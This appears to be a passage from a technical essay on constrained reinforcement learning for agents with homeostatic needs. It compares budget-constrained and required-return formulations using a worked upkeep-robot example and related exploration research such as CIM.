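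Pihlakas acknowledges that open-ended goals will remain, and proposes diminishing returns for them, so that each further coin counts for less. With a single task and hard budgets, this may not change the agent's behavior. Replacing the expected return J with ln J leaves the ranking of policies the same, because ln J rises with J. The upkeep robot's multiplier would fall from 2.5 to 0.33, but the robot would still spend half its time on upkeep. Diminishing returns help an agent balance two tasks, such as collecting gold and silver. To stop the agent from pursuing ever more return from a single task, the designer needs to cap how much of that return counts.

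### Serving the needs once the task is good enough

Another way to limit the task is to reverse the problem:

minimize J_C(π) subject to J(π) ≥ R

The agent now keeps its deviation as low as possible while earning a required return R. If R is 7.5, the upkeep robot spends half its time on upkeep, as before. The multiplier now converts task return into units of deviation, and it settles at 0.4, which is 1 divided by the original 2.5.

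The two versions respond in opposite ways when the task rewards change:

| Task rewards | Budget of 2 on cost | Required return of 7.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third | Cost 2, return 2.5 | Impossible |
| Original | Cost 2, return 7.5 | Cost 2, return 7.5 |
| Tripled | Cost 2, return 22.5 | Cost 0.54, return 7.5 |

When work yields more reward, the first robot earns more and the second takes better care of itself. When work yields too little, the second robot is dangerous because it can't reach its target. It can earn only 3.33 even without any upkeep, so its multiplier keeps rising and it stops meeting its needs. The reversed problem therefore suits a task with a known requirement that the robot can comfortably meet, such as delivering 40 parcels a day.

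The reversed agent could also pursue its needs to excess, for example by spending all its spare time on a tiny improvement in temperature. A tolerance band prevents this. Once the agent has earned enough and all its variables are inside their bands, its objective gives it no reason to do more. This is close to the resting state Pihlakas describes, though it lasts only until energy runs low or the next day's parcels arrive.

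No published study appears to have trained an agent with homeostatic needs this way, but research on exploration uses a similar method. In *CIM*, Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022) trained agents on tasks that give no reward until the agent reaches a distant goal. A bonus for visiting varied states helps the agent find the goal. A bonus added to the task reward never fades, so it keeps distracting the agent after the goal is found. *CIM* instead maximizes exploration subject to a required task return.

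The required return is always somewhat higher than what the agent last achieved:

R ← α × (latest task return), with α > 1

Until the agent first reaches the goal, both sides of the constraint are zero, so the agent is free to explore. After that, the multiplier λ rises whenever the return falls short of R, and the method divides the exploration bonus by λ or by 1, whichever is larger. If α is 1.1, the return stays at 1 and the learning rate is 1, then λ rises by 0.1 per update. Starting from 1, it reaches 10 after 90 updates, which cuts the bonus to a tenth.

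Zheng and colleagues tested the method on two simple tasks and three simulated robots, with five runs each. It reached success rates of 80% and 100% on the simple tasks, and it was the only method that consistently solved all three robot tasks. It did worse with a fixed weight on the bonus. These results support learning the multiplier, but they don't support using the constraint to limit the task, because the required return R is always higher than the return the agent achieves. An agent with homeostatic needs would have to keep R fixed, or it would maximize its task.

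*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) sets the requirement even higher. It maximizes the sum of task reward and exploration bonus while requiring that the task return equal the best any policy could achieve. An exploring agent can meet this requirement because it needs the bonus only until it finds the best policy. To meet it, the upkeep robot would have to give up upkeep entirely, since it earns its maximum of 10 only by working all the time.
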